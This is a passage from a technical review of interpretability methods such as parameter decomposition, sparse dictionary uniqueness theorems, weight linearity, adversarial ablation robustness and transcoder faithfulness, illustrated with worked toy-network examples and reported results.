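which is again a rank-one matrix. The same happens when they share a read vector. If they work on different inputs, merging them doesn't change how many parts are active, so importance minimality gives no reason to keep them apart.

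Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) use an example from Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) in which only one circuit is active at a time. Its signal passes back and forth between two blocks of neurons, while large negative offsets silence all the other blocks. Layers of width 21 can hold 64 of these rank-one circuits. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share origin or target neurons, so the weights of each group sum to a rank-one matrix. Eight subcomponents can therefore replace 64, with only one of them important at any time.

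The frequency penalty fixes this because it is lower when the 64 circuits are separate, by about 31% if each circuit is active at 100 positions in a batch.

In less artificial cases, it may be unclear whether a subcomponent should split. For example, a subcomponent might pass on a signal whenever a text contains French or Spanish, and read the two languages along different directions. It could be one mechanism for both languages or two mechanisms with the same output. If it splits, both halves are needed at any position where both languages are present, so the importance penalty rises with the overlap. At the ratio of penalties that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) recommend, a subcomponent that is important at 1,000 positions, with equal shares for the two languages, should split if the languages overlap at fewer than about 80 of those positions. If a larger batch contains 10,000 such positions,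 the threshold falls from 8% to about 6%. The answer therefore depends partly on the batch size, which is not a property of the network being studied.

The problem also seems to occur outside constructed examples. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the read vector was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They regard rank and frequency as stand-ins for simplicity and have no principled general measure of it. They also acknowledge that there may be failures they have not yet identified.

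### Grouping subcomponents into components

VPD returns rank-one pieces of single matrices, but a mechanism may involve several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) therefore group subcomponents into full components by looking for the shortest description of what is important on each input. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ is important $s_i$ times and has a total rank of $r_i$, the cost is

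$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha r_i).$$

A group counts as important whenever any of its members is. Each time, the description uses $\log_2 k$ bits to name the group, plus $\alpha$ for each rank-one piece in it. The user chooses $\alpha$. A low value favours large groups that recur across the data. Raising it shifts the preference towards small groups, which contain little to inspect on any one input.

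Consider two subcomponents that are each important $s$ times. Let $\mathrm{co}$ be the fraction of those times when the other is important too. Kept separate, they cost $2s(\log_2 k+\alpha)$. As one group they are important $(2-\mathrm{co})s$ times and have rank 2, so they cost $(2-\mathrm{co})s(\log_2 k+2\alpha)$. If $k$ is large enough that losing one group barely changes $\log_2 k$, merging is cheaper when

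$$\alpha<\frac{\mathrm{co}}{1-\mathrm{co}}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 1,024 groups, $\log_2 k$ is 10. Two subcomponents that coincide half the time merge if $\alpha$ is below 5, and two that coincide 80% of the time merge if $\alpha$ is below 20. With $\alpha$ set to 10, only the second pair would merge. The network's weights and behaviour are the same at every value of $\alpha$, so they do not determine which grouping is right.

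The threshold also depends on how many groups there are. With only 32 groups, it falls to 2.5 for the pair that coincides half the time and to 10 for the pair that coincides 80% of the time. The search is also partly random. It starts with every subcomponent in a separate group and merges two groups at a time, but it picks the best-scoring merge only about 18% of the time, to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. Another run may therefore reach a different grouping even with the same subcomponents and $\alpha$.

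Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. Their method also compares importances only at the same position in a text, so it can miss mechanisms in attention whose query and key parts work at different positions. For now, claims of uniqueness for VPD are better made about the subcomponents than about the components, even though the theory identifies mechanisms with components.

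### Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries

Mathematicians have proved uniqueness for a related problem, sparse dictionary learning. Each data vector is $y=Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are the dictionary's directions and $a$ is a code with $m$ entries, at most $k$ of them nonzero. The task is to recover $A$ and the codes from the data alone. An SAE attempts the same task on a network's activations, using an encoder to find the codes quickly.

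Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, require that no two different $k$-sparse codes produce the same vector. This spark condition holds when every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. In a plane it can hold only for $k=1$. For example, the dictionary $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ fails for $k=2$, because

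$$(3,1)=3\,(1,0)+1\,(0,1)=2\,(1,1)+1\,(1,-1).$$

If the spark condition holds and the data are varied enough, any dictionary that represents the data with $k$-sparse codes matches the original up to the order and scale of its elements. Besides this ability to represent the data, Hillar and Sommer make assumptions only about the size of the alternative dictionary.

For $k=1$, the proof is close to the argument about $W$. Each data point is a multiple of one column of $A$, so an alternative dictionary must contain a column along the same line. No two columns of $A$ lie along the same line, so each needs its own counterpart, and these counterparts use up all the columns of the alternative dictionary.

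The amount of data the theorem assumes grows quickly with $k$. One version uses $k+1$ random codes for each possible set of $k$ active entries, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ in all. With 10 directions and 2 active at a time, that is 135 data points. With 1,000 directions and 10 active, it is about $3\times10^{24}$. These amounts are sufficient, and Hillar and Sommer say they could be reduced. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theory to noisy data. It also shows that some or all of the directions can be recovered even if the dictionary violates the spark condition, the researcher overestimates its size, or the number of different active sets in the data grows only polynomially.

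Recent papers adapt this theory to SAEs. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a uniqueness result for SAEs that keep the $k$ largest latents, but the result requires exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, which SAEs on language models do not achieve. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the solution is unique and recovers the true features in the limit where almost every input contains at most one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, provided that each input contains few features and their directions are nearly at right angles.

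Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define an SAE as nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, up to order and sign. They prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee this, because for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. The two ways of writing $(3,1)$ illustrate how one dictionary can allow different codes for the same input.

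As a remedy, Nelson and colleagues propose a condition on the combinations of latents that occur in the data. For any two inputs, every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them must have nearly the same length as the vector it reconstructs. This rules out strongly overlapping directions among those latents. If the condition holds and the data are varied enough, the codes are provably close to identifiable. Unlike the classical conditions, which cover every possible combination, this one is easy to measure on a trained SAE. Identifiability here concerns agreement between runs, not correctness, though Nelson and colleagues point out that an SAE without such agreement cannot be reliably correct.

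The classical theorems do carry over to parameter decomposition in one narrow case. Suppose the network is a single invertible $n\times n$ matrix, and exactly $n$ rank-one parts sum to it. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the write and read vectors, then

$$W=UV^\top,\qquad z=V^\top x,\qquad x=(V^\top)^{-1}z.$$

The entries of $z$ are the dot products of the input with the read vectors, so the number of nonzero entries is the number of parts the network needs. The last equation makes $z$ a sparse code for $x$. Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies if the inputs are sufficiently varied combinations of at most $k$ of $n$ independent directions, with $k$ below $n$. It implies that every decomposition that never needs more than $k$ parts has the same read vectors, and the matrix then determines the write vectors. The example with inputs along $r_1$ and $r_2$ is the case $n=2$, $k=1$. *Identifiability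 of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) gives other sufficient conditions for dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, which also require many well-spread data points without noise.

Even in this case, the theorem does not fully match the training loss, because the theorem limits the number of active parts on each input, while the minimality term lowers the average number. The two are equivalent when $k=1$, since every nonzero input needs at least one part. With larger $k$, the theorem does not exclude another decomposition that uses fewer parts on some inputs and more on others.

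Superposition breaks the correspondence completely. An SAE's encoder can set a latent to zero even if its direction overlaps with the input, but a subcomponent's response is the dot product of the input and its read vector, which is zero only when the two are orthogonal. In $n$ dimensions, a nonzero input can be orthogonal to at most $n-1$ independent read vectors. VPD allots 1,024 subcomponents to each $768 \times 768$ value matrix. If all of them were in use and any 768 of their read vectors were independent, at least 257 would respond to every nonzero input. A sparse account is then possible only if most of these responses make no noticeable difference to the final output, either because they are small or because later steps suppress them.

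A uniqueness theorem for parameter decomposition would therefore have to account for later nonlinearities and allow some interference, which the theorems on sparse dictionaries do not. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) defend VPD's requirements by finding counterexamples and revising the requirements to rule them out, not by proving uniqueness.

### From a function to its weights

Other theorems concern whether a network's function determines its weights. In ReLU networks it never determines them completely, because reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. A network's weights are called identifiable if reorderings and rescalings like these are the only changes that preserve the function.

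Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that identifiable weights exist for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have a width of at least two. Each architecture has an open set of these weights, so small enough changes to them leave them identifiable. The number of independent ways to alter the function is therefore the number of weights and offsets minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights and offsets, so its function can be altered in 10 independent ways.

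But not all weights are identifiable, even in networks with no superfluous neurons. Grillo and Montúfar constructed an open set of networks in which no smaller version of the architecture can compute the same function, yet the weights can change continuously without affecting it. Two networks that differ only by such a change behave identically on every input but could have different correct decompositions, since parameter decomposition describes a particular set of weights.

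Identifying the weights still leaves open how to split them. Every entry of $W$ was known, yet the matrix had infinitely many splits. The theorems establish which weights produced a function, while parameter decomposition starts with known weights and looks for their parts.

### Counting rival explanations in small networks

Enumeration can reveal rival explanations where no theorem is available. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used it on very small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had several valid explanations, so non-uniqueness is a real concern. They tested two common interpretability strategies, one that starts with a circuit and one that starts with an algorithm.

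In the circuit-first strategy, a researcher finds a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, then works out what each neuron in that part computes. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each on its own and kept those with perfect accuracy. They then searched for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

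In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers propose a formula for XOR and then look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They test a match by changing an intermediate value in the formula, making the corresponding change in the network and comparing the outputs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas and found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly, with at least one for each formula.

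They then trained more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

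The counts are large partly because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a separate explanation each time it appears in different neurons. Someone who cares only about the algorithm would count fewer. But Méloux and colleagues also found different algorithms in the same network, and they report that preferring simple or sparse explanations did not narrow the options to one.

Their circuit test removes everything outside a circuit at once, and the lookup table would also pass such a test. VPD's rule would also require the output to stay the same when any of the excluded pieces are partly or wholly present, and some of the 85 circuits might fail that requirement. Méloux and colleagues see promise in similar criteria, which would demand a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Such criteria might reduce the number of circuits, but not necessarily the hundreds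 of ways to interpret each one. Parameter decomposition has the same problem, because someone still has to work out what each part computes after the method has found it.

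## Whether mechanisms can be added and removed independently in the weights

No choice of penalties can separate mechanisms that are not separate in the weights. Parameter decomposition assumes weight linearity, which means that mechanisms combine by adding their weights and that each one still works when the others are removed. This assumption fails for some matrices.

### Three features in two dimensions

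Stefan Heimersheim, one of the researchers who introduced APD, gives a small example of the failure. A layer represents three features as directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix},\quad v_3=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.866\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer multiplies every input by 5, so its matrix is $5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A natural guess is that it contains three mechanisms, one per feature. Each would be a rank-one part $5v_iv_i^\top$, which correctly turns $v_i$ into $5v_i$. But together the parts are too large:

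$$5\,(v_1v_1^\top+v_2v_2^\top+v_3v_3^\top)=7.5\,I.$$

Multiplying each part by two thirds corrects the sum. However, when only the first feature is on, the first part now returns about $3.33v_1$, which is two thirds of the layer's output. The read vectors for the two absent features overlap with $v_1$, so their parts contribute $(0.83,-1.44)$ and $(0.83,1.44)$, which add up to the missing $1.67v_1$. Reproducing the layer's output therefore takes all three parts even when only one feature is present.

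Changing the read and write vectors doesn't help. If the first part could be removed without changing the layer's output whenever the second or third feature was on, its read vector would have to be perpendicular to both $v_2$ and $v_3$, and the only such vector in the plane is the zero vector.

Heimersheim concludes that the matrix is one component rather than three, and APD gives the same result. He credits Bushnaq with an argument based on description length. If the plane held a thousand feature directions, describing the matrix as a thousand rank-one parts would take 4,000 numbers, although the matrix itself has only four entries.

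VPD cannot return this component directly, because VPD's subcomponents have rank one and the matrix has rank two. Suppose the three features are equally common and occur one at a time. The sparsest exact split has two subcomponents. Each handles one feature alone, and the third feature needs both. There are three such splits, one for each choice of the third feature, and all are equally sparse. When one subcomponent is active, the other is active half the time, so with 1,024 groups the grouping step would merge them only if the user set $\alpha$ below 5.

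A nonlinearity can make three mechanisms possible. Suppose the layer has three neurons, where neuron $i$ takes the dot product of the input with $5v_i$, applies ReLU and writes the result along $v_i$. The input $v_1$ gives the neurons 5, −2.5 and −2.5. ReLU turns these into 5, 0 and 0, and the output is $5v_1$, as before. But now the first matrix splits exactly into three rows, and removing the second and third doesn't change the output for $v_1$, because it changes those neurons' inputs from −2.5 to 0 and ReLU returns 0 either way.

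The two layers behave identically on inputs with one feature, but weight linearity holds for three mechanisms in one layer and fails in the other. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to determine whether weight linearity holds.

The layer with three neurons is an easy case because each neuron belongs to a single mechanism. Heimersheim raises the same objection to the toy networks on which Braun, Bushnaq and their colleagues first showed that APD and SPD work. Every weight belongs to exactly one component in the toy networks where linearity clearly holds. He expects neurons in realistic networks to serve several mechanisms, and the linearity assumption is much less certain for such neurons.

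### A weaker requirement

Heimersheim distinguishes weight linearity from a weaker property, which he calls mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose a network has mechanisms A, B and C. The weaker property requires that for every combination someone might ablate, there are weights that have the same effect. There would be weights $\theta_{AB}$ for a network without C, weights $\theta_A$ for one with A alone, and so on. Weight linearity also requires these weights to add up:

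$$\theta_{ABC}=\theta_{AB}+\theta_C=\theta_A+\theta_B+\theta_C.$$

VPD uses the same name for a requirement on a set of parts that already sum to the network, so it assumes this equation holds.

The matrix $5I$ lacks even the weaker property. The three directions add up to zero, so any matrix that sends $v_1$ to $5v_1$ and $v_2$ to $5v_2$ must also send $v_3$ to $5v_3$. Therefore, no setting of the four weights removes one feature's mechanism and leaves the other two intact.

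A neuron with a shared threshold can pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3a+3b-2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 and never both 1. Its two weights and offset are $(3,3,-2)$. Changing them to $(3,0,-2)$ makes the neuron respond only to $a$, and changing them to $(0,3,-2)$ makes it respond only to $b$, so each ablation has its own setting. But these two settings add up to $(3,3,-4)$, and a neuron with those values never responds to either input. Treating the offset as a third part restores the sum, but then neither of the other parts produces the correct output without it.

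Heimersheim doubts linearity in real networks mainly for a similar reason. When several inputs feed one ReLU neuron, its response to any one of them depends on the others. Suppose one part contributes 1 and another −0.7, so the neuron outputs 0.3. Removing the second part raises the output to 1, as if the threshold for the first had shifted. He argues that weights would have to be quite special for every mechanism to be unaffected by the removal of the others.

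Heimersheim remains undecided, and his reason for optimism is theoretical. Researchers have worked out by hand how a network could run more circuits than it has neurons, and in their main constructions the circuits' weights sum to the network's weights. But Heimersheim knows of no trained network that works this way. He and others once thought a toy network known as compressed computation was an example, but later decided it probably wasn't.

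### Whether superposition is compatible with an exact sum

In an online discussion of SPD with Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), a commenter objected to the requirement that the components sum to the weights. The commenter argued that in a network with superposition they should sum to more than the weights, because the same weights serve several computations at once. Heimersheim offers transcoders as a loose comparison. A transcoder may have 24,576 latents for a 768 by 3,072 matrix, and their pieces would sum to something much larger than that matrix.

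A respondent from the authors' side replied that in their theory of circuits in superposition, the circuits' weights "literally do sum" to the network's weights. Circuits interfere because the weights of one respond to the activations of another, but each circuit still has its own vector in parameter space. The respondent said that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions but cannot contain more circuits than it has weights. The respondent had also tried and failed to devise a general framework without weight linearity.

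That failure is only weak evidence about trained networks, which don't have to follow any framework people have devised. Having enough weights doesn't guarantee linearity either. The matrix $5I$ has four weights and only three candidate circuits, and linearity still fails.

The commenter was also dissatisfied that SPD had split only the first matrix of the MLP in the compressed-computation network and left the second whole. The respondent thought this was the right result, because giving every circuit its own way of writing back adds a lot of noise. A network therefore often works best when the second matrix acts as a single transformation of all the neurons' outputs.

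The two also disagreed about a rotation applied to five features in superposition, a case much like Heimersheim's. The commenter wanted five rank-one maps. The respondent wanted one transformation, because the network does the same thing to all five features. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a mechanism. The rotation is one mechanism if mechanisms are distinct computations, and five if there is one mechanism per feature.

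One exchange produced a testable prediction about an MLP that recognises more pairs of adjacent words than the residual stream has dimensions, and produces a particular output for each pair. The respondent first thought that SPD should find one component per pair in the first matrix, active only for that pair.

### Ablating the unimportant parts of a language model

Requiring that unimportant parts be removable in any combination tests weight linearity. If a decomposition passes, its parts sum to the network, and the important ones still work however the others are altered. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied this test to their language model of 67 million parameters. About 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use counted as important at each position, so the search for damaging masks could alter nearly all the subcomponents.

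The search used 128 texts of 512 tokens each. Damage was the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, where 0 means no change. It depended heavily on the number of optimisation steps in the search.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks on random subsets of the matrices gave a divergence of about 0.24. A model that always gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is far worse than this uniform model because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. The search changed only the remainder and parts that the decomposition had labelled unimportant.

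Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) call the decomposition somewhat robust to masks found in about 20 search steps and "clearly not at all robust" to those found in 160 or more. Text generated under the 20-step masks was not complete nonsense. They describe their search as fairly primitive, so the real worst case may be worse than the last row.

Training against damaging masks did help. The researchers ran a control without the adversarial loss, keeping everything else the same, and compared the prediction losses of the two decompositions at different values of $r$, which sets how much of an unimportant part remains. The decomposition trained with the adversarial loss had lower prediction loss, especially at small $r$, where the masks remove nearly everything counted as unimportant. This shows an advantage under heavy ablation, but it doesn't show that the decomposition can withstand a long search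 for damaging masks.

As the table shows, a long enough search can still make the main run's output worse than random, which the adversarial loss was meant to prevent.

In a post introducing their work, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) write that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which parts of a circuit the output depends on. They think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which ablate at random or remove as much as they can without changing the output. By the same reasoning, a stronger adversary might cast doubt on circuits that passed their test.

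### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) argue that a decomposition should not have to work under every possible mask, because an adversary can choose masks that make normally harmless interference from unused circuits add up. They address this by making all the texts in a batch share the same masks.

They illustrate this with someone who wants a model to forget biology and so removes the parts that matter only in biological texts. The edited model should behave normally on other texts. The chosen mask is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, the damage would be confined to that input. In a faulty decomposition, the same edit might disrupt many unrelated texts.

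The researchers concede that the unused circuits in this argument are slightly involved in the output, so a description that leaves them out is only mostly faithful. They consider the omission worthwhile because it makes the description far shorter and matters only for very particular ablations on very particular inputs.

This explains why some failures would be harmless, but it doesn't show that the measured ones are. The figures in the table come from masks that were already shared across the batch, so they remain after the remedy. A simple calculation shows how much the remedy should achieve if the interference is random. Suppose unused part $c$ adds $+e_c$ or $-e_c$ to an output, with independent random signs on each input. Averaged over many inputs, a shared mask then produces a mean squared error of

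$$\sum_c (1-m_c)^2\,e_c^2,$$

which is largest when the mask removes everything. In the earlier example of a hundred effects of 0.1, the worst shared mask shifts a typical output by about 1, compared with about 5 for masks fitted to one input. A search that runs longer gains almost nothing, because removing everything is already the worst option.

In the language model, a longer search raised the figure from 0.83 to 40.2. The calculation is too simple to rule out interference as the cause. The search adjusts masks for tens of thousands of subcomponents on only 128 texts, so it may still overfit them. Errors also pass through four layers, where later nonlinearities can amplify them. But the defence shows only that interference could cause such failures, and gives no reason to think it caused these.

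Testing the masks on new texts would help show whether the decomposition has a systematic fault. If masks from a 320-step search on one batch did similar damage on another, the decomposition would have such a fault by the researchers' own standard. If they did little damage, the search would have exploited peculiarities of the original batch.

Interference may also be less random than the defence assumes. A 2025 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that when two layers hold their features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too. Some of the resulting connections, called interference weights, exist only because features share dimensions, but they are a real part of the network. If two features often occur together, the interference between them recurs on many inputs, and a shared mask can exploit it.

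The commenter on SPD went further and suggested that networks arrange this interference to be useful, since the world has structure they can use. The respondent disagreed and said that if interference could be made helpful in general, that would be strong evidence against describing the network in terms of superposition at all.

Later work on the Transformer Circuits Thread defines interference weights as interactions that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In a toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether the weight belonged to the circuit that the model had been trained to implement. A similar measurement on the parts that VPD's adversary exploits could show whether they are interference or mislabelled working mechanisms.

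The researchers also list the lack of robustness as a limitation of their work and suspect that much higher robustness is achievable. One possible cause is that training uses a weaker search than the test does. Another is that VPD ablates rank-one pieces separately, even when they belong to the same component and cancel each other. A method that grouped these pieces during training could ablate them together, but the researchers do not know whether this would make much difference.

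A third possibility is that weight linearity holds only approximately in this network, or fails in some places. Passing the test would have been strong evidence for linearity, but the failure could also be due to a poor decomposition, because the test examines only one set of parts and another set might pass.

### The same outputs from a different computation

Transcoders avoid the assumption of weight linearity because their parts do not have to sum to anything, but the function they fit may reach a layer's outputs by another route. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network whose mechanism is known exactly. It computes the absolute value of each number in its input with two neurons per number:

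$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Most of the inputs are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns latents that match the network's neurons almost exactly.

Olah then repeated one particular input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, throughout the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that recognises $p$ and produces the whole answer for it:

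$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p^\top x-b).$$

The latents for the first three numbers also rotated slightly, so that they stayed inactive on $p$. The network does nothing special with $p$, so the extra latent describes a mechanism that doesn't exist. It lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty by replacing three active latents with one. Olah found that such latents depend on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly training rewards sparsity.

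The false mechanism gives the right answer on $p$ but can give wrong answers on nearby inputs. Take $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, and suppose only the extra latent is active. On $p$ it returns 1 for each of the first three numbers, which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the network's output becomes $(0.9,1,1)$, but the latent returns $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$. This error would barely affect accuracy on the training data, since $p$ is common and inputs near it are rare.

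The error is visible in the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the network at $p$, each output depends only on its own input, whereas in the transcoder each of the first three outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, estimated with little computation by comparing their effects on random vectors. In this toy problem the penalty removed the false latent, though the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated.

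Olah doubts that an exact match is the right goal in real models. A feature spread over ten neurons would give the Jacobian one large effect for the feature itself and nine small ones for other things those neurons represent. The small effects come from superposition, and a good description should probably ignore them. Transcoders therefore have the same problem as VPD's adversary, because a completely strict test also penalises leaving out interference.

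Olah presents these results as preliminary and with low confidence. He also notes that an ordinary transcoder can diverge from the network only to a limited extent, because it replaces one layer at a time and must match the true activations after each step. A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that it does so when this lowers the training loss.

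Parameter decomposition is not immune to repeated inputs either. Consider the first matrix of the absolute-value network, restricted to three numbers, and suppose that each input is either $p$ or a single nonzero number in one of the three places, equally often in each. The natural split has one part per number, so it needs three parts on $p$ and one on every other input. An alternative sends $x_3$ to all three places and uses two further parts to correct the first two:

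$$x_1=x_3+(x_1-x_3),\qquad x_2=x_3+(x_2-x_3).$$

The parts of this split also sum exactly to the matrix. The split needs one part on $p$, one when only $x_1$ or $x_2$ is nonzero, and three when only $x_3$ is. If $p$ makes up more than a quarter of the data, this split needs fewer parts on average, so it scores better on minimality even though the network treats the three numbers separately.

The consequences are milder than for the transcoder, because the parts still sum to the network's own weights. On $(0.9,1,1)$, the part that reads $x_3$ contributes 1 in each place, and one correction subtracts 0.1 from the first. The result exactly matches the network's output, but the explanation of how the network computes it is wrong.

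## Tests on small networks whose mechanisms are known

A decomposition can reproduce a network's outputs but misidentify the mechanisms that produce them, and this error is hard to detect unless someone already knows the mechanisms. Researchers can therefore build or train a small network on a task simple enough that they can say which mechanisms it should contain. They then decompose the network and measure how closely the parts match those mechanisms. This tests correctness directly, as long as the researchers are right about the network.

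### Two scores for a match

The first test case was the toy model of superposition, which passes five features through two numbers. The network is

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),$$

where each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Braun and colleagues take the single columns as the network's mechanisms, because an absent feature multiplies its column by zero, so the network can do without that column.

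They measure the match with two scores. The first, mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), comes from work on sparse autoencoders. Let $P_{c,j}$ be column $j$ of part $c$, and let $W_j$ be column $j$ of $W$. For each of the $m$ features, the score uses the part whose column points most nearly in the true direction:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c\,\cos(P_{c,j},W_j).$$

A value of 1 means every true direction has an exact match. The second score, the mean L2 ratio (ML2R), is the average ratio of each matching column's length to the true column's length. If the true column is $(0.6,0.8)$ and the best match is $(0.54,0.72)$, the cosine is 1 and the ratio is 0.9.

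Neither score accounts for what else a part contains. A single part equal to $W$ would score 1 on both, although it separates nothing. No SPD part can equal $W$, because all the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line and the five feature directions don't. But a rank-one part could still have unwanted entries in other columns, so the scores mean little unless someone also looks at the parts.

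Braun and colleagues tested APD on this network and on a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with SPD and added two networks with an extra layer.

| Network | APD: MMCS | APD: ML2R | SPD: MMCS | SPD: ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
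| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra layer | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra layer | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions, but its columns were about 11% too short in the small network and 6.5% too short in the larger one. Besides the simplicity penalty, Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features contributed to this error, perhaps by making each component pick up small amounts of the others. APD succeeded on the small network only after the researchers calculated attributions from the decomposed model instead of the target network, a change that did not help elsewhere.

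SPD had neither problem. It started with 20 subcomponents on the small network. Five of them each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Different random seeds gave the same result, and Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report that SPD needed less tuning than APD.

A perfect score is easy to get on this network because, as Heimersheim objects, every weight belongs to a single mechanism. Cutting $W$ into its columns scores 1 on both measures without any training. APD and SPD start from random values and have to find that the columns are the right parts, so the test does show that the optimisation works, but not whether it works when mechanisms share weights.

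### An identity layer in the middle

The extra layer in the last two networks is an identity matrix $I$, which copies its input:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,Wx+b).$$

In the small network, $I$ has rank two, so rebuilding it should take two rank-one subcomponents, both needed on almost every input. $W$ is expected to have five. SPD found all seven, and it found the expected 50 in the larger network. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) say that APD failed to find the right mechanisms here.

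Several ways of splitting $I$ into two pieces tie for the sparsest, as with Heimersheim's matrix $5I$, so no particular pair of pieces is the known answer. With five features that occur one at a time, ten splits tie. The test can confirm only that there are two pieces and that they sum to $I$.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built these networks to make a point about feature splitting. They argue that a transcoder trained on a linear layer could keep lowering its loss by adding ever more specialised latents, whereas if SPD added extra parts, its parts would no longer sum to the weights. They ran SPD but did not train a transcoder, so their experiments did not test this contrast between the two families of methods.

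The results of running both would also be hard to interpret. A transcoder with one latent per feature could handle most inputs to the identity layer with about one active latent and some error, while SPD needs two pieces, so the transcoder would look sparser. Whether its answer was wrong would depend on whether copying five features counts as one mechanism or five, and the commenter and the respondent in the SPD discussion could not agree on that. The transcoder tests described earlier, on Olah's absolute-value network and on the network that evaluates a logical formula, do not provide the comparison either, because they used different networks and measures.

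### Networks whose neurons serve several features

Braun and colleagues also trained a network in which each neuron helps compute several features. It has 100 input features but only 50 neurons, and it must output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for every feature. Each feature has its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The trained network spread each feature over several neurons and had a lower error than the simplest solution, which would give one neuron to each of 50 features and ignore the other 50.

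To compare the parts with the network, the researchers calculated each neuron's contribution to each feature by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads the feature by how strongly it writes to that feature's output. If a part is the mechanism for a feature, it should use the same neurons as the network does for that feature, in the same proportions.

APD started with 130 components, because some always fell out of use. It found a component for each of the 100 features, but the contributions were again too small. Some components also handled a second feature. The researchers detected this by removing half of the components at random, sometimes sparing those responsible for the active features and sometimes not. Sparing them usually kept the error low, but in some runs the error was high because a removed component had helped compute a feature assigned to another component.

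SPD gave a cleaner result for the first matrix, $W_\text{in}$, which feeds the neurons. It found 100 subcomponents, one per feature, whose neuron contributions closely matched the network's. This is a weaker test of shared neurons than it appears, because the result depends very little on how the neurons combine their inputs. The 100 feature directions are almost at right angles in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so nearly any $W_\text{in}$, even a random one, can be split into one part per feature, with each part responding only to its own feature.

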